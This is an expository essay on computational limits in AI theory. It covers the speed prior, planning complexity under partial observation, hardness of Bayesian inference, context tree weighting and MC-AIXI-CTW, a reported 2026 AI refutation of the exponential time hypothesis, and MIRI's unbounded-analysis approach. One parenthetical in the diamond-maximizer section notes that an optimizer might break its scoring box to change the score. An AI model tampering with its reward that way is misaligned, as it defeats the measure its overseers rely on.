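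If P equals NP, some polynomial-time program p finds satisfying assignments. Levin search then also finds them in polynomial time, because the factor 2^|p| in its running time is the same for every formula. We would already have a polynomial-time method for satisfiability without knowing it. But if the shortest such program had 1,000 bits, the factor would be about 10³⁰¹, and the method would be too slow to use.

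Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) uses the same rounds for prediction. It gives round k a weight of 2^(−k) and, within each round, gives a weight of 2^(−|p|) to every program p that has printed the data so far. A slow program first prints the data in a late round, which has little weight. A program that takes t steps has a total weight of roughly 2^(−2|p|)/t, so doubling t halves its weight.

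Unlike Solomonoff's M, the speed prior is computable. Omitting all rounds after the kth changes the total by at most 2^(−k), so a program can calculate in advance when to stop. But the probability of n bits of data may be 2^(−n) or less, and a useful prediction requires an error much smaller than that. The predictor may therefore need more than n rounds, each about twice as long as the one before.

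Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that the speed prior learns to predict every sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, and that no program can compute it in polynomial time. The second result follows from the first by Putnam's argument, restricted to polynomial time. If the predictor ran in polynomial time, so would the adversary that generates a sequence to defeat it, and the predictor would have to learn that sequence, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't assume that P differs from NP, and it applies to any predictor that learns every sequence generated in polynomial time.

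### Planning under partial observation

Suppose the agent has nothing to learn. A Markov decision process is an environment with finitely many states, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning for a fixed number of steps is tractable if the agent can always see the state. They also proved a much less favourable result for agents that cannot see the state.

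Such agents receive observations that give only partial information, so the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A standard example is Tiger, one of the test problems in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009). A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold brings a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger brings a penalty of 100. Listening brings a penalty of 1 and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the more promising door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. After two reports that agree, that door has a 97% chance of hiding the gold, and opening it is worth about 6.7 on average. The agent's best action thus depends on the whole history, or equivalently on its belief, which is the probability it assigns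 to each possible state.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis considered POMDPs with a finite horizon, where the agent acts for a given number of steps, no more than the number of states. They showed that deciding whether some policy can reach a given expected result is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A planner needs little memory because it can examine one sequence of actions and observations at a time, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

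The hardness proof uses a game on a Boolean formula. The agent sets some of the variables and chance sets the others, in a fixed order. Deciding whether the agent can always make the formula true is PSPACE-complete. In the planning version of the game, the environment secretly picks one clause at the start and gives a reward of 1 at the end if that clause is true. The state has to record only the chosen clause, the current variable and whether the clause is true yet. An agent that saw the state could concentrate on the chosen clause, but an agent that doesn't see it is certain of the reward only if it can make every clause true.

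With no limit on the number of steps, the same kind of question becomes undecidable, which is the term for a yes-or-no question that is uncomputable. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved this for the question of whether some plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. The result holds even if the agent observes nothing. In that case a plan is a string of actions, and the question is equivalent to asking whether a randomly moving machine with finitely many states accepts some string with a probability above the threshold, which was already known to be undecidable.

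A problem with finitely many states can be undecidable. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the intuition that there are still infinitely many probability distributions over those states. Suppose a ball is in a box, and each push knocks it out with probability 1/2. The ball has only two states, in or out, but after n pushes it is still inside with probability 2^(−n), which is different for every n. A program can search through longer and longer plans and will find one above the threshold if it exists, but if none exists the search may never end. The question is in Σ₁ of the arithmetical hierarchy, like the halting problem.

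If the goal must be reached with certainty, it matters only which states are possible, not their exact probabilities. There are finitely many sets of states, and *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) proves that this version of the problem is decidable.

Madani and colleagues proved that it is undecidable whether some policy has a discounted value above a given threshold. The difficulty is in comparing a value exactly with the threshold, and the same difficulty arises with ties between actions. Near-optimal policies are computable in any known, computable environment, as Leike and Hutter showed. For example, with a discount of 0.9 per step and rewards between 0 and 1, planning for 66 steps is enough to come within 0.01 of the best value. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* therefore incorrectly extends the undecidability result to finding a near-optimal policy.

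Without discounting, no such cut-off exists. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) extended their undecidability result to approximation for undiscounted problems. For instance, no program can always distinguish cases in which some plan succeeds with probability above 0.99 from cases in which every plan succeeds with probability below 0.01.

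| Environment | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| State visible, finite horizon | Does some policy reach a given expected reward? | Tractable |
| State partly hidden, finite horizon | The same | PSPACE-complete |
| State partly hidden, finite horizon, two or more agents | The same | NEXP-complete |
| State partly hidden, no time limit | Can the agent reach the goal with certainty? | Decidable |
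| The same | Can it do so with a probability above q? | Undecidable |
| The same, with discounting | Is the best value above q? | Undecidable |
| The same, with discounting | What is the best value, to within ε? | Computable |

The third row comes from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), which studies agents that share a reward but not their observations. NEXP is like NP, except that the evidence for a "yes" answer may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. P and NEXP provably differ, so planning for two such agents is intractable whether or not P equals NP. For a single agent with a finite horizon, intractability depends on the unproved but widely believed claim that P and PSPACE differ.

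Settling for a good policy doesn't generally make planning tractable either. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a nearly optimal policy unless complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal. Limiting the agent's memory helps more. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) considers whether policies with a small memory can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Because this problem is NP-complete, it is computable, but probably not in polynomial time.

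### Bayesian inference

An agent that doesn't plan may still be unable to work out what to believe. A Bayesian network compactly describes the probabilities of many variables at once. It links each variable to those it directly depends on and gives the variable's probability for each combination of their values. For 30 yes-or-no variables, such as diseases and symptoms, a full list of combinations would have over a billion entries, but the network needs no more than 240 numbers if each variable directly depends on at most three others. Inference means calculating the probability of one variable from the observed values of others.

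Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, by encoding satisfiability in a network. Each variable of a formula becomes a fair coin, each clause a node that is true if the clause is, and a final node is true if all the clauses are. The final node then has a probability above zero exactly if the formula is satisfiable. For the formula

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C),

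two of the eight assignments work, so the probability is 1/4. Exact inference can therefore count solutions as well as detect them.

The probability that a variable is true is easy to approximate when there are no observations, because one can sample the network many times and count how often the variable is true. If there are observations, one has to discard every sample that disagrees with any of them. With 40 observations that each match half the time, independently of the others, only about one sample in a trillion is left.

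Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no method avoids this problem in general. Approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard even if the estimate may be off by as much as 0.49. Suppose a program could do it, and we give it the observation that the formula above is true. The program estimates the probability that A is true. If the estimate is above 1/2, the real probability is above 0, so some satisfying assignment makes A true, and we add "A is true" to the observations. If the estimate is 1/2 or less, the real probability is below 1, so some satisfying assignment makes A false, and we add "A is false" instead. Repeating this for B and C yields a satisfying assignment. If a formula is unsatisfiable, the procedure yields an assignment that fails when we check it.

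Inference becomes tractable under certain restrictions on the network. If there is only one path between any two variables, and no variable depends directly on more than a few others, a program can do inference by passing information along the links, in time proportional to the size of the network. More generally, if one can group the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree, the running time grows exponentially only with the size of the largest cluster, so inference remains feasible if all the clusters are small. Dagum and Luby later showed that approximation is also tractable if there are few observations and no probability in the network is too close to 0 or 1.

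### Averaging over every suffix tree

Bayesian averaging can take little computation, even over an enormous number of hypotheses, if they have the right structure. Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens used this in their 1995 prediction method, context tree weighting. Its hypotheses are suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones and look back only as far as necessary. For example, a tree might assign probability 0.1 to the next bit being 1 if the last bit was 1, and otherwise look at the bit before that. The method averages exactly over every suffix tree that looks back at most D bits, giving smaller trees more weight, much as Solomonoff's prior gives shorter programs more weight.

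The number of trees grows very fast with depth. A tree of depth at most 5 is either a single leaf, which ignores the past, or a split on the last bit with a tree of depth at most 4 on each side. There are 677 of these smaller trees, which gives 677 × 677 + 1 = 458,330 trees of depth at most 5. Context tree weighting computes the exact average over all of them by updating six numbers per bit.

It can do this because (a + b)(c + d) equals ac + ad + bc + bd. Adding up the probabilities of all 458,329 pairs of subtrees gives the same result as adding up each side and multiplying the two sums. The method therefore keeps one large tree and stores a single weighted probability at each node:

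P(node) = ½ · K(node) + ½ · P(left child) · P(right child).

K is the probability of the bits seen at that node if the tree stops there. The method calculates K by predicting a 1 each time with probability (ones so far + ½)/(bits so far + 1), which is similar to Laplace's rule. At the deepest nodes, P equals K. A new bit affects only the D + 1 nodes on the path that matches the D bits before it, so the computation per bit is linear in D.

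With D = 1, there are only two trees, one that uses no context and one that uses the previous bit. In the sequence 0101010, the first bit serves only as context. The first tree gives the remaining six bits a probability of about 0.005. The second gives them about 0.098, because it keeps separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. The second tree now has 95% of the weight, and the weighted average gives a probability of 6/7 that the next bit is 1. Laplace's rule, which never learns this pattern, gives 4/9.

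Context tree weighting is not universal. It cannot learn the pattern in the sequence 0, 1, 00, 11, 000, 111 and so on, which Solomonoff's M would learn. Once the runs are longer than the context length D, the last D bits no longer show when a run will end, so the method is wrong about the end of every later run.

### A running approximation of AIXI

Veness, Hutter and colleagues combined context tree weighting with planning by sampling to build an agent usually called MC-AIXI-CTW. They described it as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It replaces both of the computationally intensive parts of AIXI's formula.

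*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011) uses context trees for prediction instead of all programs, with one tree for each bit of the percept. The trees include the agent's actions in the context but don't predict them. A shorter version, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), uses a single tree for all the bits.

For planning, the agent samples possible futures instead of examining them all. In each simulation it tries out a sequence of actions and draws the percepts from its context trees. At first it prefers actions that have done well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. When it reaches a history that is new to the search, it acts at random up to the horizon, then uses the total reward to update the average rewards for the actions along the way. During a simulation the agent updates the trees with the imagined percepts, as it would with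 real ones, and it reverses these updates before the next simulation. With unlimited simulations, the averages converge to the values a full search would give.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems. They included Tiger, mazes in which different places look alike, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and a three-card version of poker. The agent started without knowing the rules. On a workstation with eight processor cores, it came close to the best possible performance on all eight, given enough experience and search:

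| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

The agent also did at least as well as two competing methods, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever a comparison was possible, although the researchers had to write their own version of U-Tree and make several design choices for it. The tests measured the agent's learning more than its planning. When the researchers replaced the tree search with a simpler method that only averages random futures after each possible first action, the results hardly changed on seven of the eight problems. On the eighth, a version of Tiger in which the agent has to stand up before it can open a door, the average reward fell from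 3.97 to −0.97.

A ninth test was a version of the video game Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings and anything in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which earns points. Nobody knows the best possible score, so it is hard to judge how well the agent did.

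Making the agent feasible required considerable compromises. It can learn only environments that suffix trees of limited depth predict well, and the researchers thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. It looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, which is often too few for its calculations to capture the benefits of exploration. AIXI explores whenever exploration is worthwhile according to its formula, but MC-AIXI-CTW needed a separate rule that made it act at random some of the time.

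Later systems still combined a learned model with a sampled search but replaced the context trees with neural networks. The best known is MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2020. It learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without access to their rules, and in the Atari games it worked from screen images, which MC-AIXI-CTW could not have handled. But a neural network doesn't average exactly over a class of hypotheses, so the guarantees of context tree weighting no longer apply.

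Jordi Grau-Moya, Tim Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate Solomonoff induction itself in this way. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, they trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs. A trained network is still a computable predictor, so there are computable sequences it never learns, but it predicts quickly because most of the computation took place during training. Sunehag describes a similar case in chess, where a network trained on the results of an engine's searches could play strongly without searching at all. The searches had to be run only once, to produce the training data, rather than at every move.

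## How firm each of the two limits is

No advance in programming or hardware could produce a program that solves the halting problem, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction. Most claims of intractability are less secure, since they rest on conjectures that theorists believe but haven't proved. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model of theirs had disproved one of these conjectures, which hundreds of papers had relied on.

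### The Church–Turing thesis and its efficiency version

The halting theorem is about Turing machines. Applying it to every step-by-step procedure requires the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing's definition covers all such procedures. Cellular automata, modern programming languages and quantum computers look nothing like Turing machines, but none of them computes a function that a Turing machine can't.

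Physicists have described conceivable exceptions to the computability limit. In certain solutions of Einstein's equations, an observer could receive the result of an endless computation within a finite time, and so learn whether a program ever stops. Nobody knows how to build such a device, and it still could not solve the halting problem for devices of its own kind.

The efficiency version, usually called the extended Church–Turing thesis, is that a Turing machine that can toss coins can simulate any physical computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. For example, simulating a multi-tape machine on a single-tape one roughly squares the running time at worst. Because of this thesis, theorists can call a problem tractable without specifying a computer.

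Quantum computers probably violate this version. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method that factors an n-digit number in roughly n³ steps, whereas every known method for ordinary computers needs a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in n. Factoring a 250-digit number in 2020 took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one in exponential time, so quantum physics may change which functions are tractable but not which are computable.

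Factoring is probably not NP-hard, so Shor's method doesn't make satisfiability tractable. The best general quantum method for searching all 2ⁿ assignments takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Shor's method threatens much of today's encryption, though, and cryptographers have begun to replace that encryption with schemes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They chose lattice problems partly because nobody knew a fast quantum method for them. In December, The Block's *‘Big comms failure’* (2026) reported that Anthropic had published a draft quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems, of the kind that underlies the new American standards.

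### Hard cases for the polynomial line

Suppose that, on an input of n items, one program takes n¹⁰⁰ steps and another takes 2^(n/1000). Only the first counts as tractable. On an input of 10,000 items, however, the first takes 10⁴⁰⁰ steps and the second takes about a thousand. The first becomes faster only above about 2.1 million items, where both take around 2²¹⁰⁰ steps.

Theorists defend the line partly because it is convenient. A polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial time, which is not true of programs limited to, say, n² steps. They also point out that programs like the two above rarely turn up. Most known polynomial-time methods for natural problems have small exponents, and researchers tend to reduce the large ones. When Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test for prime numbers in 2002, its proved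 running time was about n¹², and others reduced this to about n⁶ within a few years.

Satisfiability is NP-hard, but that result concerns the worst formulas of each size, and modern solvers can handle many large ones. They guess a value for one variable, work out which other values follow, and on reaching a contradiction record a new clause that prevents the same mistake. Engineers use them to check chip designs, using formulas with millions of variables. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to prove that any colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue has three numbers of one colour with a² + b² = c². There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, but the computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

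The same solvers can fail on a formula with a few hundred variables. A formula stating that 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes, one to a hole, is obviously unsatisfiable, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning standard solvers use needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas. An NP-hardness proof therefore doesn't show how hard the formulas people meet in practice will be. P could differ from NP even if hard formulas were so rare that nobody could find one, a possibility Russell Impagliazzo named "Heuristica" in 1995. Encryption needs the stronger assumption that nearly every randomly chosen key is hard to break.

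Uncomputability is also a claim about all inputs together, so the two limits differ less in this respect than they first seem to. Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that, for Turing machines whose tape has one end, a single program can correctly decide whether almost all machines with many states halt, because nearly all of them soon run off the end of the tape. A satisfiability solver can still use exhaustive search on difficult formulas, but no comparable method exists for the remaining cases of the halting problem.

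Chess poses another problem because an ordinary chessboard has only one size. There are finitely many positions, so a program that stores the best move for each one runs in constant time, which makes chess formally as easy as a problem can be. To study its difficulty, theorists have to generalise it to an n × n board. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play then takes exponential time, whether or not P equals NP. Their result does not establish how hard the ordinary game is.

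Proofs that a problem is hard at a fixed size are rare, but some exist. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer studied a logical language for statements about finite sets of whole numbers. A program can decide whether any statement in this language is true, but they proved that a circuit that does this for all statements of up to 610 characters needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates. Such a circuit would not fit in the known universe even if each gate were the size of a proton. The proof does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

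### Aaronson's argument and the giant lookup table

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson argued that philosophers had concentrated on computability, the less useful of the two limits. They had long debated whether minds can do things that no program can, and tended to leave running time to engineers. Aaronson thinks that many of these debates involve functions that are trivially computable, and that the only interesting question is what resources are needed to compute them.

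His best example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. If the conversation has a maximum length, a program can certainly pass by storing a sensible human reply to every possible conversation so far and looking up the right one each time. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981. Anyone who claims that no machine could pass must therefore mean no machine of a reasonable size. With 30 characters on the keyboard, a judge can type about 10⁸¹ different messages of 55 characters, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

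Aaronson takes the same approach to John Searle and Hilary Putnam's argument that almost any complicated object carries out almost any computation if we interpret its states suitably. A waterfall, for instance, would be playing chess under some scheme that matches its states to positions and moves. Aaronson asks how much computation the matching takes. If a program that translates between chess and waterfalls could find the moves just as quickly without the waterfall, the waterfall contributes nothing. We can't tell whether it contributes from computability alone, because the translation and the game are both computable.

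One reply is that Block only needed the table to be conceivable, not buildable, because he was asking whether intelligence consists in nothing more than intelligent behaviour. He had anticipated the objection about size and answered that the laws of physics might have allowed enough storage. Aaronson's point is weaker against this argument, but it supports the more modest conclusion Stuart Shieber had defended in 2007, that passing a long enough test is good evidence of intelligence because no such table could exist in our universe.

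A second reply seems to me to be half right, if one may put it so, and needs separating from the first.

The table in the example is infeasible because it has 10⁸¹ entries, not because of how fast its size grows. A table with n¹⁰⁰ entries would be just as infeasible at n = 10, even though n¹⁰⁰ is a polynomial. The example therefore gives philosophers a reason to care about the resources a computation needs, but little reason to care exactly where complexity theorists draw the line between tractable and intractable problems. Aaronson defends that line only as a useful rule of thumb.

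### The exponential time hypothesis

If P differs from NP, satisfiability has no polynomial-time program, but it could still have one that takes, say, 2^(√n) steps. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture that rules this out, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, which is satisfiability for formulas whose clauses each join at most three variables or negated variables with "or". Under ETH, there is a constant ε greater than zero such that no program solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps, where the O allows for a constant factor. The best method so far takes about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n). ETH allows better methods to reduce the 0.386, but not to ε or below.

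OpenAI announced its disproof on 26 October 2026, in a paper called *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Anthropic followed within hours with *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT*. Both companies dated their model's proof to 16 October, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. The algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula, which also settles whether there are any. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

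2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below εn for every ε, and ETH is false. But the fraction shrinks so slowly that, even if the constant hidden in the O were 1, a formula with 2²⁵⁶ variables would have an exponent of n/2, which is worse than the older method's 0.386n.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the square root comes from. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of K nodes, with a string of bits on the link between each pair and a table of numbers at each node. The count is a sum over all strings. The algorithm rewrites this sum as several sums that each take less computation, then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process. Each extra level squares K, which doubles log K, and divides the amount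 each bit adds to the exponent of the running time by √2. That amount therefore falls as 1/√(log K).

Majdoddin also estimated how many variables a formula must have before the algorithm's proved bound beats the best older methods. For general 3-SAT he put the threshold at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²), which his improvements reduced to about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). OpenAI's main algorithm amounts to exhaustive search below about 2^(1.09 × 10¹⁰) variables. Majdoddin wrote his preprint with Anthropic's models and based the figures on the main term of the bound, but the algorithms would be useless in practice even if the figures were far off.

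Both companies also released versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to NDTV, citing WIRED. Such a check makes a gap in the reasoning very unlikely, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. The Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a somewhat weaker time bound than the paper does, according to Root.cz, but that bound still refutes ETH.

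Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, are helping to organise an independent review. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that they asked OpenAI for all its raw data and warned against treating their involvement as certification. OpenAI agreed to release the data and fund a conference. The three gave no verdict in an AFP interview carried by The Standard. A 7 November headline, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), still described the matter as open, and the group appears to have published no verdict by early December.

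Some researchers already treat ETH as refuted. Brunner and colleagues state that it is false, while Genewein and colleagues write only of "candidate refutations". For anyone who distrusts the companies' proofs, the most helpful development is a separate proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. Cook (2026) reported on 28 November, in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, that the proof is 18 pages long and that Mazor and Pass describe it as elementary and self-contained. They used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves. Given this proof and the Lean checks, it would be surprising if ETH turned out to be true.

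AI systems may also make some hardness claims more certain. In November Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The conjecture implies that polynomially many steps are not enough for any formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. Lean has checked this proof too, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quoted a statement in Anthropic's own documentation that no human mathematician had checked it.

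### Which hardness claims depend on the hypothesis

The refutation of ETH does not make any NP-hard problem tractable. The new running time still grows far faster than any polynomial, so P may still differ from NP, and claims that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected. The hardness of Bayesian inference is one such claim. The hardness of planning under partial observation requires only the weaker assumption that P ≠ PSPACE.

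ETH supports more precise claims about how long NP-hard problems take. For example, Independent Set is the problem of finding the largest set of people in a group of n such that no two of them know each other. Under ETH, no program can solve it in 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. If ETH is false, so is this claim, because a 3-SAT algorithm fast enough to refute ETH could be adapted to solve Independent Set that quickly.

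| Claim | Unproved assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No program solves the halting problem | None | Unchanged |
| No polynomial-time program plays perfect n × n chess | None | Unchanged |
| No polynomial-time program does exact Bayesian inference | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| No program solves Independent Set in 2^o(n) steps | ETH | False |
| No program solves it in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε > 0 | Satisfiability Hypothesis | Still plausible |

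The last row uses an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no program solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε above zero. The new algorithms don't come close to violating it, since they shrink the exponent by less than any fixed power of n. Brunner and colleagues show that it can replace ETH in many proofs with slightly weaker results. For instance, if a translation turns a formula of size s into a problem of size s², ETH could rule out 2^o(√n) steps for that problem, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out 2^(n^(1/2−ε)).

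The Satisfiability Hypothesis is coarser than ETH, so some distinctions are lost. Suppose k rows contain k people each, and we want to pick one person from every row so that everyone picked knows each other. Trying every choice means checking kᵏ, or 2^(k log k), combinations. ETH implied that nothing much faster was possible, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis doesn't rule out a program that takes 2^(O(k)) steps. Stefan Szeider has proposed assuming the stronger bound as a separate hypothesis.

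For other problems, the lower bound is no longer supported, but no one has found a faster algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems whose solution must form a connected network. The natural way to express connectedness in a formula uses about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n more than cancels the saving from the new algorithms.

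### Finite minds and problems of every size

A mind or a computer receives only finitely many inputs in its lifetime, none longer than some maximum. Every function on a finite set of inputs is computable, because some program stores the answers. Even the halting problem is computable when restricted to programs of up to a thousand bits. One might conclude that uncomputability never constrains an actual mind.

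The same argument would also rule out intractability, since looking up an answer in a stored table is fast. Chess on a standard 8×8 board is a constant-time problem for this reason. Anyone who thinks NP-hardness is a problem for a theory of the mind has already agreed to consider inputs of every size, so they can't dismiss uncomputability by pointing out that real inputs are limited.

We also have a good reason to consider inputs of every size. Marr's cash register will add up only a limited range of bills, but we explain what it does by saying that it adds, and the rules of addition have no largest number. A table of every bill it will ever handle would give the same totals but wouldn't explain why they are right or what the register would do with any other bill. A theory of prediction or choice also has to cover new cases, so it has to state a general rule, and that rule may be uncomputable.

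The existence of a table also doesn't mean that anyone could fill it in. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which Turing machines with five states and two symbols stop when started on a blank tape. The longest-running of those that stop takes 47,176,870 steps. The question is still open for six states, and some of the remaining machines behave like notoriously hard problems in number theory. In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a machine with 745 states that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If they don't, the correct entry for that machine is "never stops", but nobody can prove it from those axioms.

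## The case for solving a problem with unlimited computation first

Some researchers design infeasible programs as a step towards feasible ones. They work out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before asking how to solve it on a real computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research non-profit, calls this unbounded analysis.

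The argument in Yudkowsky's *Unbounded analysis* has three steps:

1. If nobody could solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody can solve it with less.
2. If you can't write down a program that would solve the problem on some enormous computer, you are confused about what solving it involves.
3. So look for the infeasible program first.

MIRI built its research agenda on this argument. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (MIRI, 2014) introduced the agenda and six supporting papers. The agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), called for a formal understanding of why a highly intelligent system would behave well. This requires knowing exactly what problem the system should solve and why the system, as built, can be expected to solve it. Researchers can start work on the problem now, although they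 can't study the system until somebody builds it.

### Chess from Poe to Deep Blue

The standard example is chess. A machine called the Turk, first shown in Vienna in 1770, later toured Europe and America, apparently playing chess and usually winning. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a person was hidden inside. Some of his evidence came from the cabinet and the way its owner displayed it, but he also argued that no machine could play chess.

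Poe compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out. But Poe wrote that "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", and even if the machine's own moves were fixed, the opponent's free choices would interrupt them. He concluded that a mind must be choosing the Turk's moves.

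He was wrong to think that a chess machine would need the whole game laid out in advance. It only needs a rule that gives a move for every position it might face, however it arose. Such a rule is a function, like addition, and gears can compute it if somebody can work out what it is.

In 1950, Claude Shannon described how to play perfect chess with unlimited computation. The method marks every final position as a win, a draw or a loss for White, then works backwards. On White's turn, a position is worth as much as the best position White can move to. On Black's turn, it is worth as much as the worst position for White that Black can move to. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can reply with a move that loses or one that draws, so White can expect only a draw. After the second, every reply loses for Black, so White should play it. The search is finite because a game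 counts as a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

Shannon knew that no machine could examine every line of play in chess. He estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰, which would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years to examine at a million a second. He therefore described a feasible method, which looks only a few moves ahead and judges the resulting positions by features such as the number of pieces left. In 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

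One of several new ideas that came in between was alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than a move already considered. With 35 legal moves at each turn, looking eight turns ahead means examining about 2.3 trillion final positions. Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision after about 3 million if it considers the best moves first. It is hard to see how anyone could have invented this shortcut, or proved that it never changes the result, without the idea of a tree of possible moves. Soares and Fallenstein want theorists to work out first how to achieve general intelligence with unlimited computation, as Shannon did for chess.

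Babbage and Ernst Zermelo both studied games of skill before there was a theory of computation. Babbage argued in his 1864 autobiography that a machine could play any such game, and described how it might look ahead. Zermelo analysed chess mathematically in 1913. *Unbounded analysis* therefore simplifies the history a little when it suggests that Shannon had an easier task than Poe because Church and Turing had since worked out what computation is.

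### A goal that nobody can reach by brute force

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares gave an example of a problem that is still at Poe's stage. Suppose you have a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, and you want it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows what program would make it do this.

Compare this with answering questions about pictures. Imagine an indestructible box that displays a picture, asks a question about it and scores the answer. A brute-force program could treat every program up to some length as a guess about how the box works, discard the guesses that disagree with what has happened so far, and give the answer that the remaining ones predict will score highest, with more weight on the simpler guesses. This is a limited version of AIXI. (The box has to be indestructible because the best plan might otherwise be to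 break it open and change the score.)

No device measures the amount of diamond in the universe, so a program meant to maximize it would have to look inside each of its guesses about the world and find the carbon atoms there. A guess may be any program that predicts the data, and nobody knows how to locate carbon atoms in an arbitrary program. More computing power wouldn't help. Soares thought that most AI researchers worked on problems they could already solve by brute force, given enough computing power, and that MIRI should work on problems they couldn't solve that way.

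### Enormous computers and hypercomputers

"Unlimited computing power" can mean a finite computer that is far too large to exist. *Unphysically large finite computer*, an entry on the website Arbital, guesses that a clever engineer might get 10¹⁰⁰ operations out of our universe. Shannon's search needs about 10²⁰ times as many, but a large enough finite computer could still complete it.

Unlimited computation can also mean a hypercomputer, which Yudkowsky's *Hypercomputer* describes as an imaginary device that answers questions no finite computer could answer, however large. The simplest example is a halting oracle, which correctly reports whether any given ordinary program stops. A level-2 oracle does the same for programs that can consult the first oracle.

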